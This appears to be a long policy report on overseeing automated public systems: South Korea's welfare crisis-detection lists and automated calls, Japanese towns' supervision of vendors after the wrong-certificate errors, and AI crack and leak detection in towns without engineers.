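Charities account for most of the improvement in the support rate. Between 2015 and 2023 the share of flagged people who received any support tripled, but the share who received public support fell from 12% to under 10%. In 2023 four-fifths of those helped got private services, such as food banks, Red Cross aid or donations. The number of people receiving public support still rose, from about 14,000 in 2015 to 132,000 in 2023, because the system flagged so many more people. It reached 298,000 by 2025, though a change in what the ministry counts could explain some of that increase.

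Seoul Shinmun's *위기신호 945만명 찾고도…긴급복지 손길은 고작 1.4%* (2026) reports that only 1.4% of the 9.45 million people flagged since 2015 received emergency aid, the benefit meant for sudden crises. Some of the others were coping, some received other help, and some were poor but had slightly too much income or property to qualify, so the low share doesn't mean that the remaining alerts were false or that officials neglected these people. Kim describes those who narrowly fail to qualify as a basic limit of the system, since finding people does not make them eligible. Local governments with many charities can still offer them something, but most have few charities.

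The most worrying cases are those that officials close without meeting anyone. Lee Jun-kyung's *Jeon Nam-do Councilor Choi Seon-guk Points Out 'Inadequate Management'* reports on an audit by the provincial council of South Jeolla, a largely rural province in the south-west. Choi, who chaired the council's welfare committee, said that officials were classing more and more people as "non-targets" because the home was empty, the person had moved or nobody could make contact. The Suwon family had been put in the same category. Nationally, about 3,000 people flagged by April 2026 still had unresolved cases, some because officials could not find them. The ministry planned home visits that June. This is a small fraction of all those flagged, but it includes only open cases, so it would leave out anyone already classed as a non-target.

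These closed cases may also affect whom the system flags later, because the agency refines its model with the results officials enter. If the model treats "no support" as a sign that someone did not need help, it will learn to give lower rankings to people who are hard to reach. Mie's custody records had a similar problem, because cases where custody was not used for lack of space could look like cases where there was no danger. The agency could avoid this problem by keeping "not found" separate from "found and coping" in the training data.

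### Automated first calls

In May 2024 the welfare ministry introduced an automated telephone system to make first contact with people on the lists. According to Bizhankook's *AI Welfare and Care Innovation Task Force Launches*, the system asks standard questions about health, money and work, and follows up on answers that suggest a crisis. Officials, who used to make the first contact themselves, can concentrate on in-depth counselling. The interior ministry had begun a separate trial in October 2023 with the companies Naver and SK Telecom, in which automated calls checked regularly on old and middle-aged people living alone.

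People answer automated calls less often than ordinary ones. The agency sends a text message beforehand and works with spam-blocking apps so that people recognise its calls. People who answer may not want to discuss debt or illness with a machine. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation comparing the results of the calls with what officials find on a visit.

The number of people in need who are overlooked depends heavily on what officials do about unanswered calls. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 flagged people need help, that 60% of people answer whether or not they need help, and that the system identifies four-fifths of the people in need who answer. It misses 24 people in need who answer, and another 80 don't answer. If officials visit everyone who didn't answer, they make at least 400 visits and overlook only the 24. If they close the unanswered cases, they overlook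 104 people, more than half of those in need.

People in need are probably less likely to answer the call. The system selects people partly by unpaid phone bills, and somebody whose phone has been cut off cannot be reached on it. People who are ill, ashamed or afraid of debt collectors may not pick up either. The selection and the call can therefore both fail for the same person, which makes the call a poor check on the selection.

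An official's visit is a better check because it provides information the computer lacks. The official can see an empty fridge or unopened letters, or ask the landlord about a tenant who has stopped answering the door. Allegheny's call screeners avoided some of their tool's errors for much the same reason. When an automated call comes first, officials who read "no problem reported" have only the person's answers to the machine's questions, and are unlikely to visit while other people are waiting. They also see fewer of the people the model wrongly flagged, which makes it harder to learn when to distrust it.

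A local government can still choose to visit households. In 2025 investigators in Gokseong, a rural county in South Jeolla, visited 4,167 at-risk households over two months, according to Asia Economy's *Gokseong County to Eliminate Welfare Blind Spots... Full Survey of At-Risk Households* (2025). Phone calls could help such a county decide whom to visit first, as long as an unanswered call moves a person up the list.

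### The case for the system

The government argues that without the system, nobody would find most of these households. The ministry's publicity quotes a woman in her eighties in Seoul who was behind on her health insurance payments. She could not get to the welfare office without a helper, and had not gone for years because she felt bad about asking. An office that waits for applications would probably never have heard from her. By the end of 2023, 2.9 million people on the lists had received some kind of help, and Kim considers it undeniable that the system has brought many people into the safety net.

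Critics would rather rely on neighbours to find people in crisis. Seok Jae-eun, another professor of social welfare, argues that tenants and neighbours often notice trouble first, and that officials should use the data to investigate cases the community has found. But community networks find far fewer people. In Gwanak, a district of Seoul, a platform linked to estate agents led to welfare support for about 20 households in its first months, while the national system helps to reach hundreds of thousands of people each year. The Gwanak households may, however, have been in greater need than the average person on the national list.

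The support rate is the usual measure of success, but it cannot show how much of this help depends on the system, because some people would have applied anyway. The agency won an award in October 2026 for raising the rate by 43.8 percentage points in ten years, according to Edaily's *AI로 복지서비스 지원율 3배 높였다…한국사회보장정보원 공공혁신 수상* (2026), though the ministry's figures imply a rise of 47.9 points.

South Korea's national auditors made a more useful comparison for a different system, which recommends vacancies to jobseekers. In 2022 they found that people applied for 13.0% of the jobs suggested by the newer version of the AI, compared with 18.4% of those suggested by an older system without AI. An equivalent test of the welfare lists would be to visit some people chosen by a simple rule, such as whose bills have gone unpaid longest, and see whether the model finds more people in need.

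There is also no good evidence that the system saves work. Kim writes that front-line staff generally experience new technology as additional tasks, and that data showing a decline in routine work are hard to find. Kim's account carries some weight because it comes from the agency that runs the system. The case for the system rests on the people it finds, and helping them depends on having officials to visit them.

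### What Korean law requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, finds that the Act's 43 articles contain almost nothing about social security. Its duties fall on AI businesses, which must tell users when they are dealing with AI and take extra precautions with "high-impact" systems. The Act lists 11 areas where AI can be high-impact, including public services, but does not mention welfare. Yang argues that the detection system should count as high-impact, because it lets the state monitor people's work, debts and phone bills and so affects their basic rights. Even if it did count, the Act does not specify what share of the names or calls an official must check.

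Older laws cover decisions made with no human involvement. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, explain that an authority may fully automate a formal decision only if a statute allows it and the decision involves no discretion. By late 2024 the only such statute concerned food imports. People can refuse other fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights, or ask for an explanation of them. Under separate guidelines on AI in online government services, agencies are only expected to "strive" to guarantee such rights.

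The welfare lists probably fall outside these rules as long as an official decides who gets help. If an office let the automated call close a case, a person could argue that a machine had made the decision. But people the system drops never receive a notice, so they have nothing to object to. Only the office can find people who were dropped by mistake, by checking some of the cases it has closed.

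Park Dong-hyun (2026) reports in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 'AI국민비서' 도입* that in August 2026 the government announced plans for ethics standards and impact assessments for public-sector AI. Kim Ki-tae and Shin Young-kyu (2025), in *국외 사회보장 영역의 인공지능 기술 적용 현황과 규제*, want rules on explanations and objections specifically for welfare AI. They also recommend hiring staff to check data quality and manage risks. Local governments would be competing with their own visiting teams for those staff.

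## Outsourced municipal systems in Japan: supervising vendors with few specialists

Japanese municipalities buy their software for resident records, taxes and welfare from private vendors, and often pay the same companies to run it. When a system makes a mistake, officials usually have to ask the vendor what went wrong and then judge whether the answer is right. They had to do this repeatedly in 2023, when convenience-store machines printed certificates belonging to other people. That software contained no AI, but the errors are still useful evidence because a town that buys an AI system will supervise its vendor with the same few officials and similar contracts.

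### How the dependence grew

Municipalities keep much the same records under the same national laws, but each had its software adapted to its own way of working. According to a government briefing from February 2026, this means every municipality has to arrange its own modifications whenever a national rule changes, and the differences make the systems hard to share. The adaptations also give the company that made them an advantage over competitors when the contract ends, because it knows them best. Local governments contracted out more work during the staff cuts of 2005 to 2010, which probably left fewer officials who knew the systems well.

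Some local governments discover how much they depend on a vendor when it leaves. At the end of December 2025, 97 of them had systems whose vendor would not build the new version that national law requires, and they had no prospect of a replacement, according to the Digital Agency's *特定移行支援システムの該当見込み（概要）（令和７年12月末時点）* (2026). The agency, which leads the government's digital policy, now asks other vendors which regions and sizes of municipality they would serve.

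It can also be unclear who is responsible for what. In 2023, 188 local governments used certificate services that involved software from Fujitsu Japan, a subsidiary of Fujitsu. For 95, the company held the data and ran the service in its cloud. For 28, it installed and maintained software on a server in the government's offices, and for the other 65 it supplied only a system that connected to the certificate service. Munakata, a city in Fukuoka prefecture, bought the service through a regional company, so it had no contract with Fujitsu Japan.

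### What an official needs to know

A specification sets out what the vendor's system must do, including when something goes wrong. To write one for a certificate service, an official needs to ask what happens if two people apply within the same second, or if somebody registers a move while a certificate is printing. Asking these questions takes more knowledge of the work than of programming. Takarazuka, a city in Hyogo prefecture, described a safeguard simple enough to include in any specification. Its system gives each application a unique number and checks the number again just before printing, so that it cannot print another person's certificate.

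The municipality has to test the system before accepting it. In December 2025, the Digital Agency and the internal affairs ministry sent municipalities a list of points to confirm. The vendor must have allowed the agreed time for testing, the test cases must not be obviously too few, and each department must be satisfied that it can carry on its work. The municipality is responsible for the final decision. Counting the test cases won't show which situations they miss. Noticing that none covers what happens after a divorce, for example, takes someone who has handled family registers.

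When a system fails, the official has to question the vendor's explanation, asking whether the engineers have reproduced the fault and how far back they have searched the logs for other cases. The official should also ask which other programs work the same way and how the city can confirm that its own server is running the repaired version. Weak answers to these last two questions allowed the certificate errors to continue for more than a year.

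### Certificates for the wrong people

Residents with a My Number card, Japan's national identity card, can print official certificates at a convenience store. No official sees the document first. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, investigated five places where residents had received somebody else's certificate.

| Place | Date in 2023 | Wrong certificates | What went wrong |
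|---|---|---|---|
| Adachi, Tokyo | 22 March, 18 April | 2 | The system was updating resident records while it processed several certificates, and a later applicant's data overwrote an earlier one's |
| Yokohama | 27 March | 10 | A print job took too long under heavy load, and the next applicant's file replaced it |
| Tokushima | 27 March | 1 | Applications from shops and from a terminal in the city office overlapped, and the later one overwrote the earlier |
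| Kawasaki | 2 May | 1 | Two people applied within a second of each other, and a program linking two systems overwrote the first request |
| Munakata | 28 June | 1 | A resident's record changed between application and printing, and the previous applicant's details came out |

Three other cities issued 11 certificates for personal seals whose registration was no longer valid. The certificates went to the right people, so nothing leaked, but this mistake would have been harder for recipients to spot than getting a stranger's residence record.

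The commission found that all the programs could confuse one applicant with the next when something unexpected happened. It considered this danger so obvious for a certificate service that Fujitsu Japan should have designed and tested for it from the start. The company held international certifications for quality management, IT services and information security in this line of business, so a city that relied on them would have seen no cause for concern.

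According to Fujitsu Japan's account of the Yokohama fault, the system created a print file for each applicant and used a control function to keep the files in order. When one applicant's file waited too long, a faulty routine released the control. The system then overwrote the waiting certificate with the next applicant's, and the first applicant's machine printed the wrong certificate.

Yokohama learned of the errors from residents. It received several reports at about 12:40, an hour after the trouble began, stopped the service at about 14:00, and restarted it two days later with a corrected program. The city knew of five wrong certificates on the first day. It found the other five over the following days by working out who else might have received one and visiting them at home. Complaints had therefore revealed at most half of the errors, even though a stranger's name on a certificate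 is easy to notice.

In Kawasaki, too, a resident raised the alarm. The city's timeline gives an unusually clear picture of how officials and contractors divided the work:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 May, 07:31 | A machine prints another person's family register |
| 11:20 | The resident reports it at a ward office |
| 11:30 | The city asks the maintenance contractor to investigate |
| About 13:30 | The city suspends the service because nobody has found the cause |
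| 3 May, 02:00 | The contractor traces the fault to the linking program |
| 10:22 | The contractor has reproduced the fault and starts the repair |
| 4 May, 17:00 | The contractor finishes searching the logs back to September 2017 and finds no other case |
| 8 May, 09:00 | The contractor explains its findings to the city |
| 23:30 | The city decides to restart the remaining services |

City officials used their authority well. They suspended the service about two hours after the complaint without waiting for an explanation, and restored the unaffected certificates first. But the contractor found the fault, repaired it, searched the logs and ran nearly all the tests. The timeline includes no independent check of the contractor's findings.

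### Repairs that missed other faults

In early May the Digital Agency asked Fujitsu Japan to suspend the service temporarily (The Japan Times, 2023). The company then inspected the systems of 123 local governments between mid-May and 17 June. Koriyama, a city in Fukushima prefecture, had already checked its systems and found no problem, but it stopped issuing tax certificates for a day to check again because the agency and the vendor asked it to.

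The Munakata error came eleven days after the inspection ended. Fujitsu Japan had found the same fault in a similar system in January 2019 but had not repaired it properly. The official who gave the resident the certificate at the city office counter could also have caught the error, but did not check whose certificate it was. Comparing two names takes no technical knowledge, but people easily stop doing it when the machine is nearly always right.

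Fujitsu Japan then asked all its customers to stop the service, according to Niigata, and searched their systems again. In Yokohama it found another faulty program, which could fail if somebody used a shop machine two or three minutes after registering a move at a ward office. The repair would take until August, but the city reopened the service on 14 July and had counter staff tell people to wait about 30 minutes before using a machine. Tsu had issued no wrong certificates, but its program also needed a repair, and the city closed the service for a day at the end of July.

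In September 2023 the commission issued formal guidance to Fujitsu Japan and to Adachi, Kawasaki and Munakata. The errors in Yokohama and Tokushima occurred before 1 April, when the national privacy law began to cover local governments. Fujitsu Japan had to build in proper safeguards, share knowledge of past faults internally, keep its customers informed and report on its progress by the end of October. Adachi, Kawasaki and Munakata had to confirm that the software gave residents the same protection as an official at the counter would. Munakata also had to train its staff to check certificates and add specific safeguards to its contracts, which had none against issuing the wrong certificate.

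The commission considered a municipality responsible for its certificates even when a vendor's software produces them. This is sound in principle, since the resident has no contract with the vendor. The cities could hardly have inspected the code themselves, but they could have required the safeguard, asked to see the test for overlapping applications, and refused to start the service without it.

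Fujitsu Japan told the internal affairs ministry in October 2023 that it had installed all the missing fixes. On 4 April 2024 the system issued another wrong certificate, this time in Takamatsu, a city on the island of Shikoku that had been using it for three months. A woman and a man applied at different shops at almost the same time, and her machine printed his residence record. She noticed and told the shop assistant, according to Jiji Press. Fujitsu Japan's *Notice regarding erroneous issuance of certificate by Fujitsu MICJET Convenience Store system* (2024) attributes the error to a program meant for a single server, which had been installed even though Takamatsu's system uses several.

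The Japan Times (2024) reported 15 wrong certificates in total for the previous year, so few people were harmed. The repeat was still serious because the company already knew about the fault and had a repair for it. Fujitsu, which was still investigating, told the internal affairs ministry that somebody had probably failed to install the repair and that its checks had not detected this. The ministry concluded that the company had serious problems with supervision, risk management and quality control. It told the parent company to establish who was responsible, inspect every customer's system again and introduce a fail-safe function as soon as possible. It also required progress reports every three months for at least a year. Most towns could not have put this much pressure on a large supplier by themselves.

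### Standard systems for 20 tasks

To reduce the differences between municipal systems, a 2021 law requires local governments to use software that meets national standards for 20 tasks, including resident records, family registers, local taxes, public assistance and long-term care insurance. Ministries write the standards, and vendors build competing products that follow them. The government hoped this would save money and staff time, make it easier to change vendor and let useful services spread faster. A national fund of about 770 billion yen covers the cost of moving to the new software.

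The government set a target date of the end of March 2026, and forecasts of how many systems would miss it rose steeply. The first row comes from the Digital Agency's *移行困難システムの把握に関する調査における調査結果の概要（令和5年10月調査時点）* (2024), which used somewhat different categories.

| Time of survey | Systems expected to be late | Share of all 34,592 | Local governments affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 702 | 2% | 171 |
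| October 2025 | 5,009 | 14.5% | 743 |
| December 2025 | 8,956 | 25.9% | 935 |

Vendors' staff shortages and related delays accounted for 95% of the late systems in the December survey. The Digital Agency explained that the move and the weeks just after it had required more engineers than vendors expected. Both the vendors and the towns that rely on them are short of skilled people.

The final number of late systems may have been higher than forecast. Local governments had moved 13,283 systems by the end of January 2026, including about 4,700 that month. To match the forecast, they would have had to move about 12,350 more in February and March. Late systems get roughly five more years, and the ministry made exceptions for them when it brought the binding standards for resident records into force on 1 April 2026.

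Staff shortages also leave less time for testing. In Itabashi, a ward of Tokyo, the resident-records vendor could not start testing the connections between systems in July 2025 as planned. Hitachi Systems finished on time for 477 local governments by moving staff between departments, according to an article it paid for in a magazine for local officials. If so, one company handled the change for more than a quarter of Japan's local governments.

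Moving to a new system can itself cause failures. On 6 January 2025, a vendor working on the new system in Shinagawa, another Tokyo ward, set up a server incorrectly and cut the resident register off from the national network. For nearly a day, nobody could register a change of address or a seal. According to the ward's *1月6日に発生した住民記録システムの障害への対応について*, staff were printing certificates from a backup system within 25 minutes, which they had practised the previous September. The ward promised to supervise the vendor more closely and to continue the drills, which, unlike the supervision, it can manage without the vendor's help.

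The Digital Agency estimates that running the systems due to move by March 2027 will cost about 250 billion yen a year, up from 140 billion before the move. The government had aimed to cut running costs by at least 30% from their fiscal 2018 level. The agency told a review panel on 11 November 2026 that this effort had not yet had the expected effect, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自治体システム、移行後の運用経費は1.8倍 デジタル庁検討会が標準化の検証開始* (2026).

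Inflation, higher wages and a weak yen explain part of the increase. Municipalities also pay for new network connections and better disaster protection, and some have to maintain old and new infrastructure side by side. Small towns that already shared a regional data centre lost the low prices they had obtained together. According to the February briefing, vendors may also be padding their estimates, and competition is weak. Nobody has clear figures for how many hours vendors worked on the old systems, so a town cannot easily judge whether a quote for a new system is reasonable. The government has started helping towns check quotes and gives subsidies towards the extra cost.

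At a ministry study group in July 2026, one participant complained that the government had prioritized the deadline and that municipalities had paid more without seeing much benefit. Another still saw common systems as the best way to bring digital tools to small towns that lack specialists.

### One design, many towns

With standard systems, oversight could take far fewer staff hours. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing thoroughly whether a system mixes up applicants takes 100 hours. If 123 municipalities each ran the test, they would need 12,300 hours. If one expert team tested the shared design and each municipality spent five hours confirming that its own installation worked, the total would be 715 hours. The team could also include specialists no small town could hire.

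The five local hours remain necessary. Takamatsu's vendor had a working fix but installed the wrong version on the city's servers, an error that no test of the design would have revealed. Two products that meet the same national standard can also have different faults, because the standards describe what a system must do and each vendor writes its own code.

Cities that share a product also share its faults. In June 2023, one wrong certificate in Munakata led Fujitsu Japan to ask all its customers, including cities where nothing had gone wrong, to stop their convenience-store certificate service. Stopping was right, and residents could easily do without the service for two weeks because they could go to the counter instead. A similar stop in public assistance or tax software would do far more harm, especially if every nearby town used the same vendor and none could lend a working system.

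For the next few years, many municipalities will have the disadvantages of both arrangements. Where the resident register has moved to the new standard and the tax system has not, the vendor must build an extra program to translate data between them. Kawasaki's error arose in a program linking two systems. Local testing matters most for these translation programs, because a shared test helps least when each program depends on which of the town's systems are late.

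On balance, standardisation should improve oversight for small towns, since most of them could never have tested a system properly. The benefit depends on the national government testing the actual products and publishing the results, and on each town having someone who can confirm what is running on its servers.

### Security duties that towns neglect

Local governments carry out the most basic security measures, but the internal affairs ministry finds that they often leave out other important ones, such as the audits, risk assessments and contract security clauses mentioned in the first section. Ishikawa also lists scanning software for weaknesses and setting security requirements when choosing a product. Most of these are ways of checking a vendor. A town that leaves security out of its contract has little basis for demanding an audit later, and without an audit it must rely on the vendor's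 assurance that the system is safe.

Until recently the ministry could only advise. An amendment to the Local Autonomy Act, in force since April 2026, requires local governments to adopt a security policy and act on it. In June 2026 the ministry issued an ordinance detailing the basic measures, which become binding on 1 July 2027. The ministry plans to survey whether municipalities comply. It also wants prefectures to help find auditors, since many small towns have at most one official for all digital work.

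The central government will do some of the checking. The ministry is building a scanner to search every local government's internet-facing equipment for weaknesses, including devices the local government did not know it had. The scanner should begin full operation in fiscal 2027. On 6 November 2026, the ministry also asked all local governments to use AI to find and repair flaws in their web systems, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. One method is to examine the source code, and another is to start from public web forms and look for a way in.

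AI testing could give a town without programmers a list of flaws in its vendor's software. But when a vendor runs the system, it also commissions the test, so the town has to insist on seeing the full results. Someone also has to decide which flaws are urgent and confirm the repairs. The ministry is organising testing companies and advisers to help, but in November it was still arranging the advisers. When a member of an official council asked why the national government did not do all of this itself, the ministry replied that municipal systems were too varied.

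### Several towns, one contractor

Municipalities can outsource the work itself as well as the software. A small town may have too few applications of one kind to justify a contractor's fee. Ishikawa describes a solution the ministry wants to spread, in which several towns give the same task to one company, which processes all their cases together. The towns can instead share a public agency that one of them has set up. Its staff work at the towns' counters and process the paperwork centrally, so the experience stays in the public sector.

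Joint outsourcing frees officials for work that needs them more, but the towns may gradually lose the ability to judge what they are buying. At first, the officials supervising the contractor have done the task themselves and recognise a wrong decision. After a few transfers and retirements, their successors know the task only from the contract and the monthly report. They can see that the company processed 98% of applications on time, but not that it misunderstood a rule about separated couples. When the contract ends, only the company knows how it handles unusual cases, so the towns may have to ask it to help write the next specification.

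This argument is based on how offices work, and no municipality appears to have measured how fast the knowledge disappears. It is plausible because outsourcing removes the everyday practice that trained new officials. It applies less to simple tasks. Any official can learn in a day to check a form for a signature, but judging who belongs to a household when deciding a benefit claim takes experience.

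Towns can protect themselves by continuing to decide a small share of cases themselves. Suppose five towns each send a contractor 2,000 applications, and 2% of the results are wrong. If officials in each town independently decided 100 of those cases, at six minutes each, the work would take ten hours per town. If they noticed half the errors, each town would find about one, which might look like an isolated mistake. By pooling their findings, the towns would have about five errors to compare. If three involved separated couples, the towns could ask the company how it handles those applications.

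The officials should decide each case before they see the contractor's answer, because otherwise they practise approving rather than deciding. Even 100 cases a year may be too few to train a newcomer. The contract could also let officials from the five towns take turns working for a few weeks in the contractor's processing centre, where they would see unusual cases from all five.

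## Inspecting bridges and water pipes in towns without engineers

Japanese towns also hire contractors to inspect their bridges and pipes, and many have no engineer to judge whether an inspection was sound. A missed crack or leak can stay hidden for years, whereas a resident who receives someone else's certificate notices at once. AI now helps find such damage faster, but somebody still has to decide how serious it is and look for damage the software missed.

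### Few engineers for half a million bridges

The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, or land ministry, counts the civil engineers who manage bridges in each municipality. Its annual report on road maintenance, *道路メンテナンス年報* (2026), gives these shares:

| Type of municipality | No engineer, November 2014 | No engineer, May 2026 | One to five engineers, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
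| Villages | 63% | 57% | 43% |
| Towns | 29% | 20% | 78% |
| Cities and wards | 9% | 3% | 61% |

By these figures, about 280 municipalities (16%) had no such engineer in 2026, down from about 400 (23%) in 2014. *今後のインフラのマネジメントのあり方について*, an August 2026 draft report by the ministry's advisory council, puts the share with no technical staff at all higher, at about a quarter, probably because it uses an older count or different definitions. The number of engineers has recovered a little, but most towns have only a handful, and one retirement or transfer can take away much of a town's knowledge of its bridges.

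Since July 2014, everyone who manages public roads has had to inspect each bridge and tunnel at close range every five years. Municipalities manage 476,876 bridges, an average of about 277 each, so each municipality has about 55 to inspect a year. Contractors do most of these inspections, and in fiscal 2025 local governments' own staff inspected only 13% of the bridges. For 46% of the bridges that staff inspected, the inspectors had neither taken the ministry's training nor held a recognised qualification, compared with 5% for bridges that contractors inspected. The officials who accept a contractor's report therefore often know less about bridges than the people who wrote it.

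Pipes are harder to inspect because they are underground. Japan has about 800,000 km of water pipes and 500,000 km of sewers, mostly under roads. On 28 January 2025 a broken sewer caused a road to collapse in Yashio, a city north of Tokyo, and a truck driver who fell into the hole died. Saitama prefecture, which owned the sewer and employs engineers, had inspected it a few years earlier and concluded that it did not need immediate repair, so having specialists does not guarantee a correct judgement.

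Parliament responded by amending the Sewerage Act in 2026. The amendment puts into law the criteria for judging whether a pipe is safe and requires sewer operators to publish their findings and repairs. The government also plans stricter inspection standards for important pipes. According to the land ministry, operators surveyed about 28,000 km of sewers in fiscal 2025 and found 465 km in the most urgent category, but had dealt with only 45 km by the end of March 2026. Municipal roads caved in 9,844 times that year. Sewers caused 1,210 of the collapses and road drains caused 4,054, while the cause of 2,550 was still undetermined.

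The ministry surveyed local governments between April and June 2026 on how they were coping and published the results in *アンケート調査の結果について* (2026). Of 4,723 departments, 59% said they could not train or keep people able to inspect structures and diagnose their condition, and 31% had no technical official to pass skills on. In villages, half of the departments had none. Administrative staff who look after infrastructure in towns and villages without engineers said they did not know what they were failing to do. In the detailed results, 78% of local governments said they needed more maintenance staff, but only 5% had definite plans to add any.

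### How AI finds cracks and leaks

To look for cracks, a drone or a camera on a pole takes overlapping photographs of the concrete. A neural network, a program that has learned from photographs on which people traced cracks by hand, then labels each pixel as crack or not. Another program joins the marked pixels into lines and converts their length and width into millimetres. This requires a scale, which some drones provide by projecting laser dots a fixed distance apart (50 mm in one example in the land ministry's review of its inspection catalogues).

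The camera limits what the software can find. If a photograph 6,000 pixels wide covers three metres of concrete, each pixel covers half a millimetre, and a crack 0.2 mm wide may leave only a faint trace. Moving closer, so that the photograph covers one metre, reduces this to about 0.17 mm but takes nine times as many photographs for the same area. Stains, joints and chalk marks from earlier inspections can look like cracks, and moss can hide real ones. Photographs also can't show where concrete has come loose behind a surface that looks intact, which inspectors detect by tapping with a hammer and listening for a hollow sound.

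Satellite surveys for leaks use radar with long-wave microwaves, which penetrate up to about three metres into the ground and reflect differently from wet soil than from dry soil. Software removes interference and separates reflections typical of tap water from those of rain, rivers and groundwater. The vendor lays the result over a map of the pipes and marks circles with a radius of 100 metres where a leak is likely. According to the land ministry's technology catalogue, this leaves about 15% of the network's length to check on average.

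People then have to find the leak itself by walking along the pipes within each circle and listening through a metal rod held against a valve or meter, or through an electronic microphone on the road. A crew digs where the listeners hear a leak.

Vendors rarely disclose how their software reaches its results. High groundwater can also make the results unusable, according to *DX を用いた漏水調査等のスクリーニング技術についての導入の手引き* (2025), the land ministry's guide for water utilities. The guide advises utilities to decide before work starts how they will evaluate the results, which takes expertise many of them lack. In the 2026 survey, 77% of departments used no new technology for maintenance, and 31% of those said they had nobody who could judge whether it was useful.

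### Toyota City's leak survey

Toyota City, in Aichi prefecture, was the first in Japan to use satellite images to look for leaks. It already planned to use another AI system to predict which pipes would fail, but had no leak records for its mountain districts to use as input. The satellite survey was meant to supply them.

The survey covered 2,217 km of pipes. The software marked 556 zones, and city staff listened for leaks inside them. They found 259 leaks in 154 of the zones. The work took about seven months instead of the planned five years, and the internal affairs ministry reports that the survey found more than three times as many leaks as earlier ones.

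Before the satellite survey, staff found 69 leaks in a year by listening along 80 km of pipe. The satellite scanned 2,217 km, but staff walked far less. ARC WATCHING's *人工衛星観測データ活用による水道DXが進む* (2024), an article in a corporate research bulletin, puts the reduction in distance at nine-tenths, which leaves about 220 km. On that basis, staff found about 1.2 leaks per kilometre walked, compared with 0.9 before. The gain per kilometre was about a third, and the rest of the increase came from walking further. The city still found nearly four times as many leaks in seven months as it had in a year, which saved water and allowed earlier repairs.

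Other cities have had similar success in the zones they checked. Kamogawa's figures come from the ministry's guide. Koriyama and Wakayama reported theirs before finishing their surveys.

| City | Zones checked | Zones with leaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 556 | 154 | 28% |
| Kamogawa | 148 | 50 | 34% |
| Koriyama, by March 2025 | 228 | 63 | 28% |
| Wakayama, by November 2025 | 134 | 31 at most | 23% at most |

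The results were worse in Morioka, in northern Japan, where the survey found fewer leaks than the city had hoped. Gifu's results show the risk of judging too early. The city used a different system, which sorts pipes into five levels of risk. After Gifu had checked only the high-risk pipes, 国土交通省's *IoT活用推進モデル事業（岐阜市上下水道事業部）*, a land ministry project summary, reported 30% lower survey costs. Once the city had also checked the medium-risk pipes, the updated summary put the saving at 16%, and the workers listening for leaks were only about 1.1 times as efficient as before.

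All these figures are for places where the software raised an alarm. Digging there shows whether the alarm was right but reveals little about leaks elsewhere. Koriyama found some leaks outside its marked zones and plans to analyse why the satellite missed them.

To estimate how many leaks its survey missed, Toyota would have to listen along some of the roughly 2,000 km of pipe outside the marked zones. If those pipes had one leak every 10 km (an invented figure), they would contain 200 undiscovered leaks, and the survey would have found only 56% of the total. Listening along a random 100 km would turn up about ten of them, enough to warn the city that it was missing a lot. This sample review of places the software did not flag needs the same skilled listeners whose work the satellite is supposed to reduce.

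### What an engineer adds

After each bridge inspection, someone has to assign one of four grades. Grade I means the bridge is sound, and grade II means preventive repairs are desirable. Grade III means the bridge needs early repair because damage may affect how it works, and grade IV means it needs emergency action. In fiscal 2024 and 2025, municipalities put 10,086 of the 181,869 bridges they inspected in grade III and 172 in grade IV. Only six other bridges in the country received grade IV in those two years, so nearly all the most dangerous bridges belong to the governments with the fewest engineers.

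The grade depends on more than a crack's width. An engineer also considers where the crack is, what caused it, whether it has grown and what would happen if the cracked part failed. A crack in a kerb may be harmless shrinkage, while one of the same width that runs diagonally near a support may mean that the beam is overloaded. The advisory council's draft acknowledges that assessing structures still depends heavily on specialists. The council wants to develop ways of measuring a structure's condition instead, which would help towns without engineers but would first require many examples that engineers had judged.

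Engineers can also notice damage that nobody trained the software to find. A model trained on cracks may miss that the river has washed away the ground beneath a pier. An engineer at the site can see that the handrail is no longer straight and look for the reason, or notice that a blocked drain is sending water down a beam. A town that buys only the crack report loses these chance observations.

The hardest decision is whether to close a bridge. Closing it unnecessarily may force ambulances and school buses to take a long detour, but if the town waits too long, people may die. An official without engineering training can close a bridge when the contractor recommends it, but will find it much harder to recognise that a reassuring report is wrong, or to keep the bridge closed when residents and the assembly want it open.

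Towns could save engineers' time by inspecting sound bridges less thoroughly. But of 331,669 municipal bridges graded I or II and left unrepaired, about 3%, or roughly 10,000, had fallen to grade III or IV five years later. Nationally, the share was about 1% for bridges 11 to 20 years old and 6% for those over 50. A drone survey might therefore be enough for many newer bridges, leaving engineers to concentrate on old ones. However, towns often cannot tell which bridges are old, because the construction date is unknown for more than a quarter of Japan's bridges.

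### Retirement, missing training and lost practice

When an experienced engineer retires, the town loses knowledge that may not be written down, such as which valve sticks or which bridge shakes when a timber truck crosses. AI may make the town less worried about this loss, though it does not cause it. Rehiring retired staff can delay the loss. In the 2026 survey, 40% of local governments said they made use of experienced older people, but only 19% of villages did.

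New officials may never acquire the knowledge. They used to learn by going out with a senior colleague, but only 30% of departments now say they pass on maintenance skills this way. Young engineers also complained that they are transferred too often. If software finds the leaks and a contractor grades the bridges, a newcomer may spend years handling reports without learning to recognise a bad one. Outsourcing has the same effect in benefit offices.

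People can also lose a skill they already have through lack of practice. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

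The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance alone, since the researchers' margin of uncertainty ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that tired doctors may have found less. Other critics doubted that a few months could weaken a skill built over many years.

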